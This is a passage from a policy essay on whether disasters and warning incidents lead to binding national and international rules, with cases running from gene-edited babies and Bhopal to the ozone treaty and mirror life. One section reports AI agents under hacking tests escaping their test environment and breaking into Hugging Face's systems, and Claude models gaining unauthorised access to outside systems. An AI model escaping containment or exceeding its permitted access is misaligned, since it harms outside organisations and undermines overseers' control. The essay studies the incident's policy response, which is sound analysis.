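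- The Biosecurity Law, in force from April 2021, requires biotechnology research to meet ethical standards and sorts it by risk.

The amendment is the clearest response to He. BioEdge calls it retrospective legislation that justifies his imprisonment. It could not have been the legal basis for his sentence, which came more than a year earlier, but it describes his conduct so closely that it is hard to imagine legislators writing it then without his case. The response time was two years and three months. The governance lag was nearly six years, counted from April 2015, when Chinese researchers reported the first edits to human embryos, which they did not plan to implant.

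The births had less influence on the other two laws. Officials were already drafting the Civil Code in 2018, and the births led them to add a clause on genes and embryos. The Biosecurity Law was also on the legislature's plan before the births were announced, and COVID-19 gave the government a more pressing reason to finish it. The timing was similar in Japan, where a chemical weapons bill was already in preparation when the Tokyo subway attack occurred.

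### Foresight rules elsewhere, and no new treaty

Many governments had banned heritable editing long before anyone could do it reliably. The Oviedo Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on human rights and medicine that opened for signature in 1997, forbids any intervention that aims to change the genome of a person's descendants. It entered into force in December 1999, nineteen years before the announcement in China. This foresight rule refutes the claim that only a shock can produce a binding rule on heritable editing. However, it binds only about thirty states, and China is not one of them. Britain stayed out partly because it considered the convention too restrictive, while Germany considered parts of it too permissive.

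Since December 2015, the US Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve edited embryos. This rule also came before the births, but it lapses unless Congress renews it.

The international response to He was advisory. In March 2019, CRISPR specialists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable editing and an international framework to govern it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Call for moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019). The World Health Organization set up an expert committee within weeks of He's announcement and published its governance framework in July 2021. Its recommendations include a registry of research and a way to report suspected violations, but no government has to follow them, and no new treaty has come out of this work.

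Countries have continued to pass laws. After the births, a Japanese government panel drafted a report in 2019 calling for discussion of legislation, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies* (2025). Japan's existing prohibition had no penalties. In December 2025, according to Japan's science and technology agency, JST, a second panel concluded that guidelines would need legal force to be effective. The Diet passed a law on July 17, 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* (2026) reports that anyone who implants an edited embryo can receive up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to ten million yen, or both. Researchers may still edit embryos in the laboratory if they submit a plan and wait 60 days.

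The Japanese ban takes effect on July 24, 2027, eight years and eight months after He's announcement. The births put the question on Japan's agenda, but the long delay makes them a poor explanation for the law, and by 2025 there were newer reasons to act. According to a 2026 briefing by Japan's health ministry and other agencies, lawmakers also adopted a resolution asking the government to keep studying possible clinical uses and to adjust the rules if necessary.

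### Companies return to the idea

By 2025, investors were backing an activity that scientists had condemned in 2018. Undark (2026) names three American startups with ambitions to edit embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Bootstrap Bio had considered trials in Honduras, where it might have avoided American rules, according to a press report quoted by Genetic Literacy Project. It shut down in late 2025, and Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders. Cathy Tie, one of those founders, then started Origin Genomics. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reported that Origin Genomics was testing its technology on cells in New York in September and hoped to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The two closures had to do with money and personal disputes, so they are not evidence that the bans worked.

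In May 2025, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year global moratorium on human germline editing. The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, which led the call, cited the lack of safety evidence, the small number of cases in which other treatments would not work, and the absence of ethical agreement (ISCT, 2025). They repeated the call that November in response to news about commercial efforts. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force, though its sponsors hope it will guide national legislatures.

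The safety argument may weaken before the ten years are over. Hunt describes two new studies that used base editing, a more precise form of CRISPR that changes a single letter of DNA, on human embryos. Amander Clark, a reproductive scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in the studies, told Hunt that she had considered embryo editing a "non-starter" six years earlier and that the new work made its use for treatment possible again. Scientists still see serious obstacles, but if researchers overcome them, governments that banned the technique mainly because it was unsafe will have to decide whether they also object to it for other reasons.

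### Fear, blame and the number of governments

The missile crisis frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev, the two leaders who could sign an agreement, because both had faced the prospect of a war that would destroy their own countries. Fallout from nuclear tests was also already reaching voters who had no part in the arms race. The gene-edited births worried mainly scientists, ethicists and patients' groups, who could condemn He but could not pass a law. The Chinese government could pass one, and it was also embarrassed by the births, which may be why the legal response was fastest in China.

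The two events also differed in who could be blamed and how. Each superpower could accuse the other of causing the missile crisis, but neither could put the other on trial, so they had to bargain. In He's case, the obvious culprit was one man in one country. China could respond with a trial and a change in domestic law, and other governments could treat the problem as a Chinese one. Blaming He alone was convenient, but it overlooked the other scientists who had known of his plans and the existing rules' dependence on voluntary compliance.

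The test ban could be useful with very few members because the three governments whose ratification brought it into force had carried out almost all nuclear tests. France and China refused to join and continued testing in the atmosphere, but the ban still ended most of the fallout. Embryo editing requires only a laboratory and a fertility clinic, so a single permissive country could undermine a ban that all the others observed. In UA.News' *Japan to introduce penalties for reproductive genome editing*, Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University warns that people may avoid Japan's law by travelling to countries with weaker rules. A treaty would need nearly universal membership to stop that travel, yet most governments have less to fear from a foreign clinic than they had from foreign fallout. Hunt counts 70 countries whose law already forbids heritable editing, and a treaty would add little within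 their borders. The governments whose consent matters most are those that have not acted, and they face no pressure from victims in their own countries.

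## Shocks that produced no binding international rule

Large numbers of victims do not guarantee a treaty either. A gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and governments responded with a convention that few of them joined. The reactor accidents at Fukushima, Japan, drove more than 100,000 people from their homes in 2011, and led only to a non-binding declaration. These cases count against the claim that shocks are sufficient for binding rules. They also help explain why a shock can fail to produce one, because they stalled at different steps between the shock and the rule.

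### Two anthrax cases and a treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it did not set up an inspectorate. A state that suspects a breach can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto action against itself.

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government publicly questioned this account in March 1980, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention were holding their first review conference in Geneva. Sweden wanted the convention to have a committee to investigate complaints, but the Soviet Union opposed it. In 1986 the parties settled for an annual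 exchange of information about laboratories and unusual outbreaks. The exchange is a political commitment rather than a legal duty, and many governments have not taken part.

The response failed mainly because outsiders could not establish what had caused the outbreak. Foreign scientists could not investigate the site, and some, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible that meat was the source. In May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city to work out where the victims had been on the day of the release. In 1994 the team reported that most had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

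The Sverdlovsk release is weak evidence against the claim that shocks are enough to produce binding rules. Soviet officials knew about it long before the public did, so it was not a shock in the sense used here. A government that controls the site of an accident can sometimes keep it from becoming a shock.

The parties eventually tried to add inspections. They began studying verification in 1991, before Yeltsin's admission, and started negotiating a protocol to the convention in 1995. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. It would have required governments to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits and investigations. On July 25 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and commercial secrets.

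Less than eight weeks later, someone began posting letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. A full draft treaty was available at the time. Yet at the review conference that began in November 2001, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference was suspended for a year. When it resumed, the parties agreed only to hold annual meetings on subjects such as national laws and laboratory security, and the convention still has no inspectors.

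The missing step was consent, because the United States had refused the protocol before the attack and the attack did not resolve its objections. The protocol was also poorly suited to this kind of crime. It was meant to uncover secret government programmes, whereas the FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists doubt the FBI's conclusion. If the FBI was right, inspectors visiting his laboratory would have found a lawful research programme.

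Congress responded to the letters with controls on possessing pathogens, which took effect in 2003. The shock therefore helped close a gap in American law but did not end the international lag. In April 2004 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The resolution is binding, though not a treaty, and it addresses an attack like the letters better than the protocol would have. But the September 11 attacks and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network explain its adoption at least as well as the letters do.

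### Bhopal and Fukushima

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, began to leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal run by an Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. National governments responded within a few years. India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986 and tightened its factory safety law in 1987. In October 1986, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia had shown that the danger was not confined to India, the US Congress passed a law requiring companies to tell nearby communities about their hazardous chemicals.

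The international response took much longer. In June 1993 the members of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents. It requires employers to identify and control major hazards, and governments to keep dangerous plants away from housing. The convention needed only two ratifications to enter into force, which it did in January 1997, twelve years after the leak. Only about twenty countries have joined, including India in 2008 but not the United States. Bhopal therefore contributed to a binding international rule, but the rule does not apply in most countries.

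By the time the ILO acted, much of the outside world had stopped paying attention to Bhopal. In *Signposts on the road to recovery*, Mitchell counted 163 articles on the disaster in major American newspapers in 1988, but only four between January 1993 and February 1994, the period in which the ILO adopted its convention. He observes that successful disaster laws usually pass within weeks or months, while the losses are still fresh. His figures cover only the American press. The victims in Bhopal had certainly not forgotten, but they could not pressure foreign parliaments to ratify the convention.

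Fading attention is not a complete explanation, since an earlier chemical accident with a smaller toll led to stronger international rules. In 1976 a plant near Seveso in Italy released dioxin over a populated area, and in 1982 the European Community adopted a directive on industrial hazards that bound all its members. Mitchell argues that Europe could apply the lessons of Seveso so widely because the Community had taken on the job of harmonising national regulations. The ILO can also adopt a convention, but it binds only the members that choose to join it.

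The Fukushima accident drew much attention and led to a specific proposal. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and fuel in three reactors melted. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, notes that the accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but led the IAEA only to a non-binding action plan.

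Switzerland then proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required countries to design new plants to prevent large releases of radiation, and to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. The parties agreed in 2014 to hold a diplomatic conference on the proposal. But the United States and Russia opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety. The declaration contains similar principles and asks governments to report on how they apply them, but it creates no legal obligation.

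American officials argued that an amendment would take years to enter into force and would leave different countries under different rules. This concern was reasonable, because three-quarters of the parties would have had to ratify it. But the amendment would also have put pressure on countries with many old reactors to pay for upgrades. The European Union wrote a similar safety objective into a binding directive in July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference, so it was possible to put the technical standard into law. The international amendment failed because countries did not agree to it.

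Governments had been similarly reluctant after Chernobyl to accept rules on preventing accidents. Such rules can cost far more to follow than a promise to share information about the next accident.

### COVID-19 and an agreement nobody can sign

COVID-19 only partly fits this category. It was not sudden enough to be a shock in the strict sense, and it has produced one modest binding instrument and one larger instrument that is not yet in force.

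One modest result of COVID-19 was a set of amendments to the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries detect and report outbreaks. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) had already rewritten the regulations in 2005 after SARS. In June 2024 they amended them again, adding a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alert. The amendments entered into force for most countries in September 2025, about five years and nine months after Chinese officials reported the first cluster of infections. Changes to the regulations bind each WHO member unless it objects in time, as the United States did, so the amendments didn't need a long ratification campaign.

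The larger instrument is the Pandemic Agreement. WHO describes it as legally binding and says its members adopted it on May 20, 2025. They managed this by postponing the difficult details of how countries would share dangerous pathogens and the products made from them, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026). Those details will go into an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing".

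Under the proposed exchange, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens with pandemic potential. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to about 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the agreement, reports that manufacturers would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

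Governments disagree about nearly every part of this exchange. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that negotiators in September were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, and how an advisory group should report. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that the African Group wants countries or regions to keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would have to sign one contract to obtain access and another with WHO to share the benefits. The pandemic helps explain the proposal. Some countries bought far more vaccine than they needed while others waited, and a country that gives away its samples without a contract has little to bargain with later.

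The negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. Another round ended on November 13 without a final text, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told delegates that the real deadline was "the next pandemic". No country can sign the agreement until WHO's members adopt the annex. It would then need sixty ratifications to enter into force. Leaders at the UN issued a political declaration that autumn calling for the talks to conclude quickly, as Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports, but the declaration does not bind them.

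Even if the talks succeed, the outcome will be less useful without the United States, where many of the companies that would make vaccines in a pandemic are based. The United States says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on January 22, 2026, so it is outside both the organisation and the amended regulations.

The agreement stalled at the solution step, although governments adopted the main text first. This protected the parts they had already agreed on, but they had to settle the most contentious question more than five years after the outbreak began, when they were under much less pressure.

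### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, a rival AI company, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

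The attack counts as a shock despite its limited damage because it was sudden and public and revealed a possible harm. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted in November that the disclosed incidents had caused neither widespread deaths nor more than $1 billion in damage. The attack is also a warning incident, because a more capable system could escape in a similar way and do much more harm.

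Governments and companies first responded with voluntary measures. In September, President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tam's *United States* lists the accord among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards. The same month, the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. The 1963 hotline agreement likewise did not restrict what either side could build.

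In November, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which makes an early treaty unlikely.

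The EU already had a binding law, the AI Act, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on August 2, a few weeks after the attack. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office issued its first formal requests for information on August 29, including questions about model safety. By mid-October, the press had reported that the office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The office had not found a breach or imposed a penalty.

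Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the attack, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale. A Commission official told reporters that the law would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If courts accept this interpretation, the shock will have extended an existing rule without new legislation.

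American states had also started regulating frontier AI before the attack. California's law, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, took effect in January 2026. New York finished its law that spring, and it applies from January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

Members of Congress have introduced bills, but none has become law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outside users and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not apply to the attack that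 prompted it, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. The Chernobyl notification convention had a similar weakness.

Other proposals would go further. The FRONTIER Act, developed from a June draft, would require audits and incident reports and let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Another bill would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release, replacing the voluntary approach of a June presidential order. That order does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

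The attack is not the only reason for this activity. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a report that a bipartisan Senate bill owed more to an Anthropic researcher's resignation than to the attack. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but many of them may have been thinking about electricity prices rather than escaped AI agents.

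The main obstacle in Washington now seems to be a lack of agreement rather than a lack of attention. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Even voting together, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

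Two binding measures on AI followed in late 2026, but they address other hazards. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. On December 2 an EU ban took effect on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). By early December no new binding rule, national or international, addressed AI agents escaping from tests.

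It is too early to conclude that the attack failed to produce a binding rule. The Oil Pollution Act passed almost seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The same interval after the attack would end in December 2027, and Birkland's two-year limit would end in July 2028.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

The Option Space looked at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to see when warning incidents lead to international agreements. It proposed five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

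- **Existing institution:** a trusted body can bring governments together, supply technical expertise and draft a treaty.
- **Clear attribution:** people can tell what caused the harm.
- **Cross-border harm:** the damage directly affects several countries.
- **Aligned politics:** the governments that matter have compatible interests, despite their rivalries.
- **Ready solution:** a workable technical or policy response already exists.

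Chernobyl met all five conditions for a rule on reporting accidents. The table applies the same conditions to the other cases. Several entries are matters of judgement, especially those on politics.

| Event | Existing institution | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | Binding international result by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Convention on reporting accidents, in six months |
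| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | No | No | No | No | Partly | None |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | ILO convention with about twenty parties |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No treaty |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Little | No | Yes | None |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Amended health regulations |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | No | Yes | Limited | No | No | None so far |

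The pattern broadly supports the proposal, but no single condition decides the result. The Fukushima accident had a known cause, and states had an institution and a draft amendment to work with, but they adopted no binding rule. Clear attribution is also not strictly necessary. Scientists and governments still dispute whether COVID-19 came from an animal or a laboratory. The Option Space describes this dispute as a notable barrier to cooperation, yet WHO's members amended the health regulations. They could agree on how to report future outbreaks without settling the origin of COVID-19.

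The Option Space predicted that people would struggle to trace the harm from AI incidents to a cause, but after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI identified its own agents within days. The paper was more accurate about the lack of an international body. No organisation has a role in AI comparable to the IAEA's in nuclear power, so there was no obvious place to negotiate.

"Aligned politics" is the condition most at risk of being true by definition. If we decide that politics were aligned because governments signed a treaty, no case could count against the condition. This problem does not arise for the anthrax letters, because the United States had rejected the protocol before the attack. For Fukushima, the evidence comes from the negotiations themselves, so it is less independent of the outcome it is meant to explain.

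The conditions also have to be judged for each proposed rule, not just for each event. Every proposal made after Chernobyl involved the same institution (the IAEA), the same cause and the same cross-border fallout, but governments' interests aligned on the light duty to report accidents and not on more burdensome safety standards. A list of conditions that ignores the burden a rule would impose will be too optimistic about rules that constrain powerful countries or companies.

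*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a Chatham House paper, similarly argues that responses to crises work best when they can use existing organisations, expertise and monitoring. It recommends drafting treaty frameworks before an AI crisis. Its claim that crises produce governance "of some kind" is more confident than the evidence here allows. Its examples include the Basel III banking standards after the 2008 financial crisis and clearer norms on state behaviour after the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. Basel III binds banks only where national authorities write it into their own rules, and norms are not binding, so crises may well be better at producing governance than law.

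All of this rests on only seven events, which can cover at most seven of the 32 possible combinations of five yes-or-no conditions. Most of these events lacked several conditions at once, so we cannot tell which missing condition mattered most. The Option Space also chose its events partly because writers on AI often cite them, and derived its conditions from the same events. It describes the result as a rough map rather than a predictive model.

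Fukushima alone shows that a severe, widely reported shock does not always produce a binding international rule, even when states have a draft to consider. But people chose to discuss Sverdlovsk, the anthrax letters and Fukushima because the international response disappointed them, and Chernobyl because the response did not, so these cases cannot show how often shocks fail to produce binding rules.

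## Binding rules adopted before a disaster

The Hague Declaration of 1899 and the Oviedo Convention show that governments sometimes adopt binding rules without waiting for a shock. People who think shocks are necessary can still reply that governments act early only when they give up nothing of value. Five arms treaties and the ozone agreements of the 1980s test that claim.

### Antarctica, outer space and the seabed

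Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, and it entered into force in June 1961. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. It also bans nuclear explosions, which Argentina had pressed for the treaty to do. The United States proposed the treaty in 1958, after all twelve countries had taken part in an international research programme that brought Soviet stations to Antarctica. Seven of the twelve claimed territory there, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped.

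The closest thing to a shock before the Antarctic nuclear ban came in February 1952, when Argentine forces at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party, hurting nobody. The incident showed that the territorial dispute could turn violent, but it had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, which nobody had tested in Antarctica. The ban is therefore a clear case of a rule adopted before a disaster.

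The Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October, forbids states to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. By then both superpowers had set off nuclear explosions in space. In July 1962 an American test called Starfish Prime, 400 kilometres above the Pacific, knocked out some streetlights in Hawaii and left radiation that disabled several satellites. But missiles had carried those warheads up for immediate detonation, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 already prohibited such tests. The 1967 treaty addressed weapons stationed in orbit, and there is no evidence that anyone had put one there, though the earlier tests may have made governments more willing to act.

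The Soviet military kept part of the option by developing a missile that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full orbit. When the American government disclosed this system in November 1967, it argued that the tests did not breach the treaty, because the missile did not complete an orbit and carried no nuclear warhead.

The Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972. It bans fixing nuclear weapons to the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, had raised the military use of the seabed in a 1967 speech mostly about its minerals. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military installations there, but the United States wanted to keep the listening devices it used to track Soviet submarines. The final treaty covers only a weapon that neither side seems to have built.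 Both already had nuclear missiles on submarines, which are much harder to find than launchers fixed to the seabed.

An American hydrogen bomb spent almost three months on the Mediterranean seabed in 1966 after a bomber broke up over Palomares, Spain. The accident showed the danger of flying bombers carrying nuclear weapons, and a ban on seabed launchers would not have prevented it.

### Germ weapons and blinding lasers

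The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the weakest example of foresight, because several governments had already built germ weapons and Japan had used them. Japanese army units spread plague and other diseases in China during the Second World War, killing at least thousands of people. American officials then gave the scientists responsible immunity in exchange for their data. When a Soviet court tried twelve Japanese servicemen in 1949, Western governments dismissed the trial as propaganda, and the killings did not become widely known in the West until the 1980s.

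The convention meets the definition of a foresight rule only because the earlier atrocity was hidden and so did not cause a shock. It would be misleading to say the convention came before the harm. The Geneva Protocol's ban on using germ weapons is a better example. Polish delegates proposed it in 1925, when the known attacks were mainly by German agents who had infected horses and other livestock during the First World War.

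A lesser event also preceded the convention. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died near Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, after an aircraft sprayed the nerve agent VX in a test. The deaths helped turn Congress and the press against the army's chemical and biological programmes, and President Nixon ordered a review in 1969. That November he gave up biological weapons but kept a chemical arsenal. Since VX is a chemical weapon, the sheep deaths explain the scrutiny better than they explain his decision. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear weapons and did not want poorer rivals to copy them. Britain had first proposed a separate biological treaty in August 1968, because disputes over inspection were holding up a ban on chemical weapons.

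Blinding lasers were much closer to deployment than orbital bombs or seabed launchers. By 1995 the US Army had a contract for a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company was advertising another portable model. Sweden had campaigned for a ban since the 1980s, and the International Committee of the Red Cross had gathered medical and military experts to make the case for one. The Pentagon dropped its opposition in September 1995. The following month, the army cancelled its weapon and governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol entered into force in July 1998.

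Lasers had injured individuals' eyes before then, but no army had blinded troops on a large scale. This is the most impressive of the five cases because governments gave up weapons that companies were ready to sell. However, armed forces kept most of the uses they valued, because the protocol permits lasers that dazzle temporarily and does not cover blindness that range-finders or other lawful lasers cause by accident.

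### Did the ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were releasing chlorine high in the atmosphere, and that the chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States acted on this prediction in 1978, when it banned CFCs in most spray cans before anyone had measured a clear loss of ozone. However, spray cans were the easiest use of CFCs to replace.

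International action was slower. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but required no cuts in CFCs. In May, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third since the early 1970s. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs from mid-1998.

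The usual account is that the discovery of the ozone hole broke a deadlock that industry had maintained for a decade. If the hole was the shock, the response took about three years and seven months, ending when the Montreal Protocol entered into force in January 1989. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, rejected this account in his 1991 book *Ozone Diplomacy*. He wrote that the negotiators relied on projections of a slower, global loss of ozone rather than on the hole, because the models had not predicted the hole and scientists did not yet know whether CFCs had caused it.

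The dates support Benedick. In August and September 1987, scientists flew the research missions that connected the ozone hole with chlorine, and they announced their first findings two weeks after the Protocol was signed. Governments had also set the timetable for the Protocol before news of the hole came out. At Vienna in March 1985, they asked the UN Environment Programme to restart talks on CFC controls, aiming to sign an agreement in 1987.

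However, Benedick had helped to negotiate the Protocol and had some reason to present it as farsighted. Even if negotiators did not take the ozone hole into account, they could still have felt pressure from voters who had seen satellite images of it. At Vienna, the European Community and a group that included the United States could not agree on what to limit, but in 1986 American producers accepted the idea of international limits. The producers had reasons other than the hole. They feared that Congress would regulate them alone, and DuPont, the largest producer, thought it could have substitutes ready in about five years if the market would pay for them.

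The content of the agreements helps to separate the two explanations. Governments first agreed to halve CFC use, a compromise suited to a gradual and uncertain risk. After scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole, DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and in June 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. The first cuts were therefore mostly a foresight rule, which the hole may have sped up, while the full phase-out was a response to measured damage.

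### Does foresight work only when restraint is cheap?

Sceptics can explain most of these cases without crediting governments with much foresight. They argue that governments act early only if restraint requires little sacrifice, if nobody yet depends on the technology, or if nobody could verify compliance, which makes a ban easy to promise.

| Agreement | What governments gave up | Who depended on it | How others could check |
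|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty | Possible bases and test sites | Nobody | Inspectors may enter any station at any time |
| Outer Space Treaty | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Nobody | No inspection of satellites |
| Seabed Treaty | Fixed launchers, inferior to submarines | Nobody | Observation from outside |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Existing weapons and programmes | Military laboratories | No inspectorate |
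| Blinding lasers protocol | Weapons close to production | A few manufacturers | No inspections |
| Montreal Protocol | Half of the main CFCs | Makers of refrigerators, foam and electronics | Reports on production and trade |

The arms treaties fit the view that governments accept early bans on weapons they don't much value. The Soviet Union was an exception. Its leaders did value germ weapons, and after signing the Biological Weapons Convention they secretly expanded their programme. A government may sign an early ban on something it still wants and then not comply.

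The point about checking is weaker, because the Antarctic Treaty has some of the most open inspection rules in arms control, and governments have used them since the 1960s. But research stations contain few military secrets, so governments had little to fear from inspections. A stronger version of the objection is that governments accept early bans when inspectors would find nothing they want to hide.

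The Montreal Protocol is the main counterexample to the claim that binding rules adopted before a disaster tend to cost little, since whole industries used CFCs. But counting it as a rule adopted with foresight requires accepting Benedick's disputed account of its history. Even if he is right, the expected cost was lower because the cuts were gradual and the producers expected to sell the replacements.

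Domestic regulation also provides evidence. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators handled toxic chemicals, nuclear power, recombinant DNA, ozone and the greenhouse effect. They expected to find that the government had "botched the job", but found that regulators often limited possible damage in advance and tested for hazards before harm appeared. Some of these technologies were already in wide use, so restraint meant giving something up. However, a good safety record does not prove that the precautions worked. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledge that the country might have been lucky, or that some of the harm had yet to appear.

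They also explain why waiting for a shock can be a poor way to learn. Trial and error requires mistakes that people can notice and reverse, but some environmental mistakes affect the whole planet, do lasting damage and stay hidden for years. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. This is a reason to adopt restraints early even when they are expensive, though it does not show that governments will.

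### Mirror life

Mirror life ought to be an easy case for adopting a binding rule before a disaster. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack it.

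In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published a 299-page technical report. Several of them had previously regarded a mirror organism as a long-term scientific goal, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. The group estimated that the capability was at least a decade away and acknowledged that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage, because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. The danger is a prediction from known biology, and nobody can safely test it by making the organism.

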